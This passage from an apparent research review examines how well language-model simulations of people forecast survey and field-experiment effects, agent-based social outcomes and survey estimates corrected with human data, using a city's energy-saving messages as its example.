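| Two regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models' errors were only 7% larger than the regressions' on realism, but about twice as large on treatment effects. A city that checked only realism would have missed this difference. The comparison is not quite fair, because the regressions had human data to learn from and a city with a new message may have none.

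The realism of the simulated answers was an equally poor guide to which countries' effects the simulations predicted accurately. When countries were ranked by error in the answers and by error in the predicted effects, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, the ten countries with the most realistic answers and the ten with the most accurately predicted effects had three in common, while two random sets of ten would share one or two.

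Li and Ji then chose prompts as a city would have to, by comparing simulated answers with those of people who had received no intervention. This method favoured a prompt that added the real answers of six similar people, which produced the most realistic answers from all three models. But that prompt made the predicted treatment effects less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude 3 Haiku's error for tree planting rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Another prompt, which told the model to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their behaviour, made the answers more realistic in only some cases, but it made the predicted effects more accurate in eight of the nine combinations.

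### From belief to action

The largest errors were in predicting tree planting, the outcome closest to real behaviour. Among the human participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with the number of trees planted (0.11). The correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers and 0.75 with the prompt that used reasoning from values. The model seems to predict people's behaviour largely from their beliefs.

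Li and Ji tested how closely the model's predictions followed the content of a message by rewriting three of the interventions, including a version of each that pushed in the opposite direction. The predicted effects on belief and policy support generally changed as expected, but those on tree planting did not change in any consistent direction. The model may have identified the messages as being about climate without predicting how they would affect behaviour.

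Li and Ji conclude that the exaggerated link between belief and action explains only part of the error, and that the models fail to capture how a particular intervention leads to behaviour. When Li and Ji told the model not to assume such a link, its errors on tree planting grew for all three interventions. Telling it that behaviour changes less than attitudes reduced its errors for one intervention, made little difference for another and increased them for the third. The prompt that tied belief to action most tightly gave the most accurate estimates of the effects overall.

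The practical risk for the city is that a simulation will favour messages that change opinions over those that change behaviour. A leaflet about melting glaciers may make people more concerned, yet they may still run the washing machine at six o'clock. A sticker on the machine may get them to run it at midnight instead, even if their opinions stay the same.

The pattern held in two further experiments with 20,785 participants, but these also concerned climate change and used the same three models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. All three are small and were old by late 2026. The study is strong evidence that realism can fail as a check, but it provides little information about the size of current models' errors.

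### Forecasts that do no better than zero

Comparing a simulated effect directly with the human effect avoids the problem with realism but may still show very little. Researchers often use an equivalence test, for which they choose a margin, such as 0.10 standard deviations. The simulation passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two effects lies inside that margin. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimated difference.

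Shao and colleagues asked how a "model" that always predicts no effect would fare. Its error is simply the human effect, so it passes whenever

human effect (ignoring its sign) + 1.645 × standard error < margin

Suppose a message raised people's intention to save power by 0.05 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.03. A forecast that is always zero, whatever the message, would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10, because 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.03 = 0.099. If a language model passes the same test, its developers can truthfully report that it matched the human effect, but the result doesn't show that the model responded to the message. Before paying for a simulation, anyone with the human estimate and its standard error can check whether a forecast of zero would pass.

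The human experiment may also be too small to be useful. With a standard error of 0.07, the second term alone is 0.115, so even a simulation that matched the human effect exactly would fail at a margin of 0.10. Shao and colleagues calculate that a simple experiment with two equal groups needs about 540 people per group for a margin of 0.10, and about 136 for a margin of 0.20.

They applied the check to GPT-4's predictions for the 156 comparisons in Ashokkumar's archive, with a margin of 0.20.

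| | GPT-4 passes | GPT-4 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting zero passes | 42 | 30 |
| Always predicting zero fails | 16 | 68 |

GPT-4 passed 58 times, but a forecast of zero would also have passed in 42 of those cases, and always predicting zero would have passed 72 times over the whole set. The other 16 passes are evidence that GPT-4 responded to what the messages said, because a simulation that ignored the messages but had the same random noise would be expected to get only 1.58 of them. GPT-4's high correlation also suggests that it responded to the messages, but the total of 58 passes is not evidence of this. The reanalysis by Shao and colleagues was exploratory, and they chose the margin themselves. At other margins from 0.15 to 0.30, however, the passes that a forecast of zero would also have earned were still a majority of GPT-4's passes, or close to it.

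A forecast that every message will have zero effect may be hard to beat on accuracy, but it is useless for choosing between ten messages because it rates them all the same. A simulation can therefore be less accurate than that forecast and still be useful for screening messages.

### Tests on stronger models

Shao and colleagues also tested a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two experiments about social norms. One told Americans that 79% of them think people in the United States should try to fight global warming. The other gave people in 11 countries the equivalent figure for their own country. The messages changed people's intentions to speak up about the climate by only 0.007 and 0.031 standard deviations, and Sonnet predicted 0.028 and 0.040.

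Sonnet showed no sign of GPT-4's tendency to double effects. It passed three of the team's four registered equivalence tests, but a constant forecast of zero would have passed all four. Two smaller models, Qwen and Gemma, also passed the test of the American message's average effect, although they predicted that the message would slightly backfire.

The more revealing result concerned what people thought others believed, which the American message was meant to correct. These beliefs shifted by 0.351 standard deviations among people, while Sonnet predicted a shift of 0.065, less than a fifth as much. Sonnet did predict that the people who had most underestimated public support would change their minds most, and it got the strength of that pattern nearly right. The team singled out this result after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the registered tests. Even so, a city relying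 on Sonnet might have dropped its neighbour message, expecting residents to barely take it in.

Hoq and Weninger compared three models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines, sometimes with a label showing an AI system's verdict. The label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 16.8% in a small Llama model's. Llama's share may be high partly because its ratings vary too little in other ways. GPT-5.2 also came closest to the human gap in ratings between headlines that suited a reader's politics and headlines that didn't, while Llama showed no gap. Here the more realistic model also predicted the label's effect more accurately. Three models and one experiment aren't enough to overturn Li and Ji's finding, but very weak models may well be both unrealistic and inaccurate about effects.

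The best results so far come from asking language models to predict an effect directly, without simulating respondents. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked what the effects would be. A typical question was how much an offer would change the probability that a visitor to an online shop buys something. The models had no internet access. Each also gave a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time.

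GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers that came out after its training data ended. These are the average squared errors, in squared standard deviations, on those papers:

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 0.040 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's error was about half that of always predicting zero, and chance variation in the human results accounts for some of the remaining error. Its forecasts also mostly no longer exaggerated the effects. Where they were one unit higher, the real effects were 0.86 units higher on average. For five of the six models that Vivalt tested, the forecast ranges contained between 75% and 83% of the results, close to the intended 80%, and wider ranges went with larger errors. Forecasts that show where they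 are less reliable are especially useful to a city deciding what to test.

This does not show that asking a model directly for a forecast is better than having it simulate people, because Vivalt's models were newer than the GPT-4 used in the Nature study and the experiments were different. She also compared the models with simple benchmarks, not with experts forecasting the same studies. Her sample favours detailed plans whose outcomes she could match to published results. Longer plans tended to go with better forecasts, so a city that enters a two-sentence description of a leaflet should expect less accurate forecasts.

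Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of household electricity use is half the average, that error is about 2.7% of average use, and a 2% saving is an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. The city needs a 1% saving to cover the cost of its mailing. Small effects are probably easier to forecast than large ones, so the error in the city's case might be well below the median, but it would have to be very small for the forecast to show whether the mailing would cover its cost.

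### Have the models read the results?

A language model might predict an experiment's results well only because they were in its training text. That may be why Peng and colleagues' digital twins showed people's attachment to defaults in a classic experiment but not in a new one. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and compared human ratings with those of several models. After the rewording, the models' ratings were less like people's, by an amount that varied between models. If a model had judged the original scenarios by their content, its ratings should have stayed as close to people's after these small changes in content. The study compared ratings of scenarios, however, not treatment effects. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised the American norm experiment in all 20 of Shao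 and colleagues' attempts, but it may not have known the results. In the main test, it never gave the published figure when asked, without a persona, for the true level of public support.

However, GPT-4's correlations remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by the end of its training data. Vivalt used only papers that appeared after each model's cut-off, searched for earlier mentions of their results in talks, abstracts and news stories, and tested whether the models could recall anything about them. The models' answers showed no recall of the papers she kept, but some recall of papers she had excluded because their results had leaked early. This suggests that the test detects at least some leaks, though a leaked result could also influence a forecast without appearing in the answers. She also removed up to half the sample, starting with the papers each model had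 forecast best, because these were the most likely to have leaked. The forecasts for the remaining papers were still more accurate than using those papers' average effect as the prediction.

Memorised results therefore can't explain most of the recent success, which probably comes from familiarity with similar experiments. This is a reasonable basis for a forecast, and an expert who has read a hundred trials of energy messages predicts the next one in the same way. But such familiarity helps less as interventions become less like those in the training text, and recent economics papers may contain few unfamiliar interventions. Vivalt wonders what is gained by research whose results a model can forecast so well, and asks whether economists should attempt more ambitious projects. Models would presumably forecast the results of those projects less accurately.

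### Field experiments and clicks

Most of the experiments that researchers have simulated measure what people say they think or intend. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested whether GPT could predict the results of field experiments, which change something in people's ordinary lives and record what they do. They took 1,261 conclusions from 276 papers in leading economics journals. For each one, GPT read a description of the experiment and chose between the true conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. If the true conclusion was that housing vouchers reduce employment, for example, the alternatives were that vouchers increase it or make no difference.

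GPT chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 33% for blind guessing. A fairer baseline is probably higher, because journals prefer to publish effects, so a guesser who always ruled out "no relationship" would be right about half the time. The test covered only the direction of effects, because the researchers removed any figures from the conclusions. For example, "increases income by 30%" became "increases income".

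Chen and colleagues put each question to GPT several times. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, so asking again does not protect against these errors. The failures were concentrated in experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. This is a problem for a city whose preferred intervention is a message about what the neighbours do, because such a message relies on a social norm.

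Website experiments can test how well language models predict the size of effects on real behaviour. The news site Upworthy ran thousands of experiments in which different visitors saw different headlines for the same story. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to predict how often a typical user would click on each headline. The predicted differences between headlines were only 39% as large as the real ones. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* points out that this was close to an ideal case for a language model, because the outcome was simple and the interventions were entirely text. Corrections based on human clicks could close the gap, but the researchers had thousands of past experiments of the same type to learn from.

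The models overestimated some effects and underestimated others, so no single correction factor would fix all their forecasts. GPT-4 roughly doubled the effects in the survey experiments, GPT-4o-mini predicted less than half the effect on clicks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted a fifth of the change in beliefs about other people. A company that halved its forecasts after reading the Nature study would have predicted about a fifth of the true effect on clicks.

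### What the forecasts are good enough for

Generating ideas requires almost none of this evidence, because a poor idea does the city little harm. Of the other three uses, screening has the best support, because it depends on ranking, which language models do best. How much it helps depends on how well the model ranks the particular options being considered. Suppose the city runs a trial of the three messages that the model ranks highest out of ten. If the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with the true effects of those ten, the best message will be among the three nearly nine times in ten, assuming that effects and errors follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.4, that falls to a little over half the time, compared with three times in ten for a random draw. The lower correlations in the megastudies are therefore a better basis for planning than the 0.81 across unrelated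 experiments. Despite their results, Li and Ji also accept using simulated effects to screen designs before human studies.

The city can make screening safer by considering how uncertain each forecast is. In Vivalt's data, ranking interventions by the top of their range instead of by the central forecast would have changed between 21% and 40% of the top tenth. A message with a modest forecast and a wide range may deserve a place in the trial more than one with a slightly higher forecast and a narrow range, because it could turn out to work much better than expected. The city should also include some messages that work through habit or example, since a simulation is most likely to undervalue those.

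The methods differ most in how accurately they estimate the size of an effect. The simulated respondents in these studies have overestimated or underestimated it by factors of two to five. Direct forecasts by the newest models are much better, good enough to serve as the city's expectation before it collects its own data. Even so, a city that plans its trial around a forecast twice the true effect will recruit only a quarter of the households it needs, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. It may then discard a message that works.

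None of these studies supports replacing a human test with a forecast when the city could run the test. The best forecasts are of well-documented economics experiments, and the errors on measured behaviour are too large and too varied to correct without human results. Spotify adds that the assumptions behind a simulated test become less plausible the more a new intervention differs from past ones, which is when a company would most like to avoid a real test. But if a cold snap is due on Thursday and the city has to send something, there is no time for a trial, and the alternative to a forecast is an official's guess. Vivalt argues that the forecast then only has to beat that guess. On present evidence it often would, and the city could act on it as long as it can afford a mailing that saves nothing.

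## Simulated groups and societies

The forecasts so far treat each resident separately, but residents also influence one another. A household may start saving energy if it hears that the whole street is cutting back, or give up if it sees its neighbours leaving their lights on. To predict the result for a whole city, a simulation has to include these reactions as well as each household's first response to a message.

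### From individual rules to group outcomes

In an agent-based model, like those that epidemiologists use, the researcher writes rules for artificial individuals, called agents, and a computer applies them repeatedly as the agents interact. The group outcome results from these interactions and isn't programmed directly. *Design of policy digital twins incorporating multi-level agent based modelling* (2026) lists uses including evacuation planning, national COVID policy and the modelling of entire economies.

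The best-known example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) describes a version in which households of two types start in random places. A household stays if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own type, and otherwise moves to a random empty spot. Every household would accept being outnumbered two to one, yet they end up in large blocks of a single type. This happens because a household that moves leaves its old neighbours of the same type with fewer of their own type nearby, which may make another of them leave.

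According to Epstein (1999), such a model demonstrates that a set of individual rules is sufficient to produce a group pattern. He also accepts, in a passage quoted in *ABM fundamentalism* (2016), that producing the pattern is not enough to explain it. Real segregation may have other causes. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, note that Schelling's model leaves out structural racism and redlining, the practice of denying loans to certain neighbourhoods. A city that took the model as the full explanation might fund a tolerance campaign without addressing redlining.

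### Replacing the rules with language models

Anyone can read Schelling's rule, change the threshold from a third to a half and run the model again. But critics have long complained that people don't follow such simple rules. In newer simulations, each agent has a written description and often a memory of past events, and a language model generates what it does next. The agents can plan, argue and spread rumours, and the researcher doesn't have to foresee every situation. For example, the city's simulated residents could complain to each other about a new tariff even if nobody had written a rule for that.

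In exchange, researchers give up much of their control. They can't trace why an agent acted as it did, and the same input may produce a different action next time. Details that look trivial can also change the result. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player earns more by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Every agent's instructions were to be strategic and maximise its payoff. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when these instructions were a bulleted list than when they were a paragraph. The gap was about as large with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 point with DeepSeek V3.2. Changing how the agents saw the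 history of the game made little difference, so it is hard to predict which choices matter.

In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) regain some control by running the same simulated world with and without a one-sentence rule in each agent's description, such as a dislike of living in the minority. They repeat the comparison with different models and wordings. Of the 23 rules, 12 clearly changed the group outcome in the predicted direction. Others were fragile. For example, a dislike of inequality could raise or lower contributions to a common fund, depending on how it was worded.

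The team also reads the record of what agents did. In a simulation meant to show generosity spreading from player to player, contributions sometimes changed in the first round, before anyone had seen a partner's choice. Imitation can't explain that change, although the final total would have looked like evidence of imitation.

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, write that the training that turns language models into polite assistants may also make agents built on them avoid conflict. A simulation of an unpopular tariff could then miss protests against it. They favour hybrid simulations that keep written rules for some parts.

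Checking for all this costs money. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a simple run with 100 agents cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in mid-2025. Testing ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, would take 1,000 runs and cost $5,000. With a more capable model, each run cost $100, so the same test would cost $100,000.

### The dispute over validation

Larooij and Törnberg mainly argue that language models make agents more lifelike but don't solve the older problem of showing that a simulation is accurate enough for its purpose. They reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour. Twenty-two relied mainly on subjective checks, such as asking people whether the agents seemed believable, and 15 of those relied on such checks entirely. Some studies used a language model as the judge. Most reported a single run, although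 another run might have ended differently.

About half the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, which is better than was usual for older agent-based models. But many of these comparisons didn't test what the simulation was meant to show. For example, if a simulation is meant to show how a social media algorithm affects what people share, showing that the agents write like real users does little to validate it. One person classified all the studies. The search ended in March 2025, so newer work may be better.

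Larooij and Törnberg describe two reasons to trust an agent-based model. It can be so simple that everyone sees why a pattern appears, as in Schelling's model of segregation, or it can be detailed and closely matched to data. In their view, simulations built on language models are too opaque to meet the first standard and do not yet meet the second. Reproducing a famous pattern is also weak evidence that a simulation is valid, since agents that form echo chambers, for example, may be repeating research literature the language model was trained on.

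Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more hopeful, though they were not replying directly to this review. They identify five problems, all of which they consider tractable: too little variety, errors about particular groups, excessive agreeableness, human-looking results that come from non-human processes, and failure in unfamiliar situations. Their suggestions include giving models more detailed personal information, training them on social science data, and asking them to predict behaviour as an expert would instead of playing a person. They also want researchers to publicly register simulated predictions before collecting human data.

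The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Anthis and colleagues think simulations are ready for pilot and exploratory studies, and Larooij and Törnberg also find them most productive for early exploration. Both think using simulations to test policies is much harder to justify. The papers differ over how soon that might change. Much of the hopeful evidence comes from the 70 survey experiments and the interview-based twins, in which each simulated person answers alone, so it doesn't test how simulated people influence one another. Larooij and Törnberg left such work out of their review for that reason.

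### Same total, different people

Modelling individuals accurately helps, but their interactions can magnify small errors. Suppose 100 households each save power only once a certain number of others are doing so. The first needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, which needs 99. The first household starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are saving. If the second household needs two others instead of one, the average number needed rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the first household saves alone.

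Conversely, very different individuals can produce the same total. Suppose 60% of households save power on a typical evening in each of two districts. In the first, every household weighs the bother of saving against the benefit. It values the benefit at $3 and the bother at anywhere from $0 to $5, with every amount equally likely on a given evening, so it saves power on 60% of evenings. In the second, 60% of households always save because they consider it a duty, and the other 40% never do.

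The city then introduces a $1 fine for each evening on which a household doesn't save. In the first district, saving is now worth $4, so households save on 80% of evenings. Suppose that in the second district, a third of the dutiful households decide that $1 is a fair price for a warm evening and stop saving, while a quarter of the others start. Saving there falls to 40% + 10% = 50%.

| | Before the fine | After the fine |
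|---|---|---|
| District that weighs costs | 60% | 80% |
| District that acts from duty | 60% | 50% |

A simulation built on the first rule would match past totals in both districts, then predict that saving in the second would rise by 20 points when it actually falls by 10. Records of individual households would reveal the mistake, because in the second district the same homes save every evening. But Lucas's objection would still apply, because even those records couldn't show how dutiful households respond to a fine if nobody has ever paid one.

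Researchers have found this ambiguity in real data. *Exploring social theory integration in agent-based modelling using multi-objective grammatical evolution* describes a computer search for rules that could explain patterns of alcohol use. The search found many alternatives with different strengths and weaknesses. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) sets out the general approach, which starts from the group outcome and evolves simulated individuals that produce it. Such a search could give the city rival models, like the school's three models of its students, on which to test the fine.

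Research on cooperation in networks shows how much the choice of behavioural rule in a model can matter. In a well-known theoretical model, players imitate their neighbours, and cooperators survive on a grid by forming clusters. A planner who believed this might try to raise cooperation by arranging who is next to whom. Researchers in Spain tested the idea with 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 (*Gender Differences in Cooperation*). Some played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid, each with four neighbours, and others played on a network where some players had many more neighbours than others. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) reports that cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% on both.

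*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) explains why the arrangement makes no difference. Real players include steady cooperators, steady defectors and "moody conditional cooperators", whose choices depend on what their neighbours did and on their own last move. With this mix, a fixed network neither helps nor harms cooperation. (The planner that McKee and colleagues trained did raise cooperation, but it kept changing the links in response to how people behaved.)

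### Language models on the same network

The Spanish experiment is also an unusually good test for language models, because it recorded each person's choices as well as the total. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) put language models in the students' places, with the same networks and payoffs. Two players who cooperated earned 7 points each. If only one cooperated, that player earned nothing and the other earned 10. If neither cooperated, both earned nothing. The agents chose between "green" and "brown" so that the model would be less likely to recognise a famous game.

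The team tried nine models on the grid and kept the one closest to the students, a version of Llama 4. The models' levels of cooperation varied widely, so the good match at group level is partly a result of that selection. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among the students, and it was similar on both networks. But average cooperation was lower than the students', at 29% against 37% on the grid and 31% against 40.5% on the uneven network.

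Individual behaviour matched less well. On the grid, students' personal cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for the simulated players. On the uneven network the spread was about right, but individual rates were still off. When both groups are ranked from least to most cooperative, each simulated player's rate differs from that of the corresponding student by 9.1 points on average. Players who did no reasoning and tossed a coin weighted to the students' average would have differed by only 7.4 points, although using that average gives them an advantage.

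The simulated players also responded to their neighbours differently from the students. On the grid, their chance of cooperating again after a round in which they had cooperated differed from the students' by an average of 39 percentage points across different levels of cooperation among neighbours. Replacing a fifth of the simulated players with ones that chose at random reduced this difference to 25 points.

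This is a serious problem for a city that wants to tell residents what their neighbours are doing, because the effect of that message depends on how people respond to others. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that a group-level match may help to forecast a total under similar conditions, but not to predict how people would respond to an intervention. Their evidence comes from one game. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to compare individual choices again to find out, because the group total would look convincing whether or not the models had improved.

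### Two simulations of public policy

Another, more practical question is whether policy simulations predict better than a simple statistical forecast. In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), who work at the consultancy PwC, simulated how people in the United Arab Emirates changed their movements during the pandemic. They gave a language model ten invented personas, a date and a score for how strict the rules were. The model returned each persona's chances of going to work, to the shops and so on. The researchers averaged these and fitted two numbers per category to convert the averages into Google's measure of movement, using data from April 2020 to March 2021.

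They tested the result on ten dates from October 2021 onwards. For comparison, they used gradient boosting, a common statistical method that combines many small decision trees. These are the typical errors, in percentage points of change from normal movement:

| Category | Gradient boosting | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
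| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Public transport | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Time at home | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Average | 32.5 | 25.8 |

The simulation's average error was 21% lower than the statistical forecast's, but only because of workplaces, where the statistical forecast was so inaccurate that something had probably gone wrong with it. Across the other five categories, the simulation's average error was higher, at 29.4 points compared with 24.9. Koaik and colleagues also list an even simpler forecast, that tomorrow will be like today, but give no result for it. The numbers were fitted without data from the test dates, but the language model came out years later and its training data may have included information about the period.

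To see how people would respond to different rules, the researchers varied the strictness score for one day in April 2020. The simulated share of people staying at home was 73% under looser rules, 93% under the actual ones and 95% under the strictest. These results are plausible, but nobody observed how people behaved under the looser or strictest rules that day, and the researchers say the exercise doesn't establish causal effects.

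*Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* is closer to the city's problem. It uses a survey in which 1,068 Dutch tenants answered questions about energy-saving renovations on a scale from 1 to 5. Each simulated tenant has one label for what they fear, such as higher rent, and one for what they hope to gain, such as comfort. The researchers trained two small language models on 4,600 answers and tested them on the remaining answers about attitudes.

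The paper reports no forecast made without a language model, but its figures are enough to calculate a simple one. Always predicting 3, the neutral answer, would be right 36% of the time, with an average error of about 0.91 points.

| Method | Exactly right | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 without labels | 24.8% | 1.48 |
| GPT-3.5 with labels and reasoning | 30.9% | 1.03 |
| Best trained model, by average error | 36.4% | 0.87 |
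| Always answering 3 | 36.0% | 0.91 |

The labels clearly helped GPT-3.5, but six of the nine versions tested had larger errors than a forecast of 3 for every answer, and the best version's error was only 0.04 points smaller. A forecast that used the average answer to each question would be harder to beat. The study also compared the simulation only with what tenants said they cared about. No tenant was offered a renovation, so the study can't show who would accept one.

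Neither simulation has clearly outperformed a simple forecast. The ten personas and the simulated tenants all answer separately, so these studies don't test whether simulated neighbours influence one another as real ones do. The city could measure this influence among real neighbours by sending its message to half the homes in some streets and to none in others, choosing the streets and the homes at random. If the homes that receive nothing save more in the first group of streets than in the second, the message is spreading between neighbours, and a simulation of the city should reproduce that difference.

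## Combining simulated answers with human data

Once the city has results from those streets, it can test the simulation against them and, if the simulation passes, rely on it for other questions. It can also use the results to correct the simulation's answer to the same question. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call the first approach heuristic validation and the second statistical calibration. They accept heuristic validation for exploring ideas, but argue that only calibration can support a firm conclusion about people.

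### Why a check in a related case can't rule out bias

In heuristic validation, researchers compare simulated and human answers in one study. If the effects point the same way or correlate well, or if readers can't tell the two sets of answers apart, the researchers then use the simulation without correction where they have no human answers. For example, a city might find that its simulated residents reacted to last year's recycling leaflets much as real residents did, then use the simulation to predict who would accept a new electricity tariff.

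Hullman and colleagues take two conditions that would make such a substitution safe from Ludwig and colleagues' *Large Language Models* (2024). First, the model's training text must not contain the cases used to test it. Researchers usually can't check this, because the companies behind the largest models rarely publish their training data.

Second, the model's errors must be unrelated to whatever the researcher wants to compare. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose 60% of homeowners and 40% of tenants would accept the tariff, a gap of 20 points, and the simulation is right about 90% of the people in each group. If every error turns a homeowner's refusal into an acceptance or a tenant's acceptance into a refusal, the simulated gap is 70% − 30% = 40 points. If every error goes the other way, the simulated gap is 50% − 50% = 0. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Naoki Egami's team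 in which labels with 90% accuracy biased an estimate by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

The city can't tell from the recycling leaflets whether this will happen with the tariff, since the errors on recycling may have had nothing to do with who rents. To find out, it would have to ask real tenants and homeowners about the tariff, which would give it the comparison it wanted from the simulation.

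Hullman and colleagues credit Manning and Horton with a rigorous version of the check, in which the researcher lists every case of interest in advance and randomly chooses which ones to test on people. If the city can build 400 messages from a fixed set of openings, reasons and pictures, it could test a random 40 on residents and use the simulation's errors on those to estimate its typical error on the other 360. The simulated result for any single message could still be far off, and the estimate doesn't cover messages outside the list.

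### How the correction works

Calibration uses human answers to the actual question. Suppose the city wants to know what share of residents would run the dishwasher after ten at night for a discount. It draws 10,500 residents at random from its records, which give their age, housing and household size. It asks 500 of them, also chosen at random, and has a language model predict an answer for all 10,500. The best-known method for combining the two kinds of answer is prediction-powered inference:

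estimate = average of f over the N + average of (Y − f) over the n

Here f is the simulated answer, Y is the human answer, N is the number of residents with only a simulated answer (10,000), and n is the number with both (500). If the model predicts that 80% of the 10,000 would say yes, the first term is 80%. If 65% of the 500 say yes but the model predicted 78%, the second term is −13 points. The estimate is the sum of the two terms, 67%.

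The model's bias cancels because it appears in both terms with opposite signs. A model that predicted 15 points more for everyone would give 95% − 28 points, which is still 67%. Over many random samples, the first term averages E(f), the mean simulated answer in the population, and the second averages E(Y) − E(f). Their sum is E(Y), the true human mean, however wrong f is.

The same sum can be written as 65% + (80% − 78%), the human average plus a small adjustment. By chance, the share of residents predicted to say yes is slightly lower among the 500 than among the 10,000, so the city raises its estimate by 2 points, which is all the simulation contributes. Wei and Zhu (2026) point out in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that survey statisticians have long corrected estimates this way.

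The method doesn't require an accurate model, but it does have other requirements. The 500 and the 10,000 must come from the same population, or the city must be able to weight them to match it. The city must produce both sets of simulated answers in the same way, so it can't switch to a newer model halfway through. The model must not have been trained on the 500 answers, since it would then fit them unusually well and the measured error would be too small. And 500 answers must be enough to measure the error reliably. Even then, the corrected estimate from any one sample can be wrong, just as a poll can.

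### How much precision it adds

The city doesn't have to apply the full 2-point adjustment. It can multiply it by a weight λ, and Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the weight that makes the estimate most precise:

best λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

Cov(Y, f) is the covariance, which measures how far human and simulated answers vary together, and Var(f) is the variance of the simulated answers. With this weight, the variance of the estimate is Var(Y)/n × (1 − r² × N/(n + N)), where r is the correlation between human and simulated answers. A survey of people alone has a variance of Var(Y)/n, so the combined data are as precise as a larger human survey of this size:

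effective sample = n / (1 − r² × N/(n + N))

At r = 0.3, this is 500 / (1 − 0.09 × 10,000/10,500), or about 547 people. The table also gives the result if the city always applies the full adjustment, assuming simulated answers vary as much as human ones.

| Correlation | Effective sample, full adjustment | Effective sample, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 303 | 520 |
| 0.3 | 345 | 547 |
| 0.6 | 588 | 761 |
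| 0.8 | 1,111 | 1,280 |

Increasing the effective sample from 500 to 547 narrows the margin of error on a share near 50% from 4.4 percentage points to 4.2. Using a million simulated answers instead of 10,000 would increase the effective sample only to 549. If the model is weak, the full adjustment adds more noise than it removes, so the city would do better to ignore the simulation.

A high correlation is hard to achieve because the model needs the same kind of information about all 10,500 residents. Peng and colleagues' digital twins reached only 0.20, and they require long questionnaires that few cities have. Prompts with demographic facts reached 0.15. At that correlation, combining the city's 500 interviews with simulated answers would give about the same precision as 511 interviews alone.

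Results from real surveys are similarly modest. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) introduced this approach to social scientists, treating language models as "potentially informative observations". According to Hullman and colleagues, combining that study's 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones gave a result worth at most 11,275 human decisions. Wei and Zhu used the method to estimate averages for 83 questions about opinions and health. The best language models added less than 3% to the effective sample size, while conventional statistical models trained on human answers added 7% to 12%. Language models have an advantage when a question is new. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions were about as good as those of a conventional model trained on 1,000 human answers.

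Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, had only 100 human answers to each of three questions, on diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the average error of their simulations ranged from 35% to 86%, depending on the method. Correction with the best weight reduced it to between 3% and 5%. But this was only a small improvement on using the 100 people's answers alone, raising the effective sample size by less than 7% on average and by 14% at most. Applying the full adjustment cut the effective sample size by about a third or more. The team also found that a researcher with few human answers should use most of them to correct the model's output rather than to train the model.

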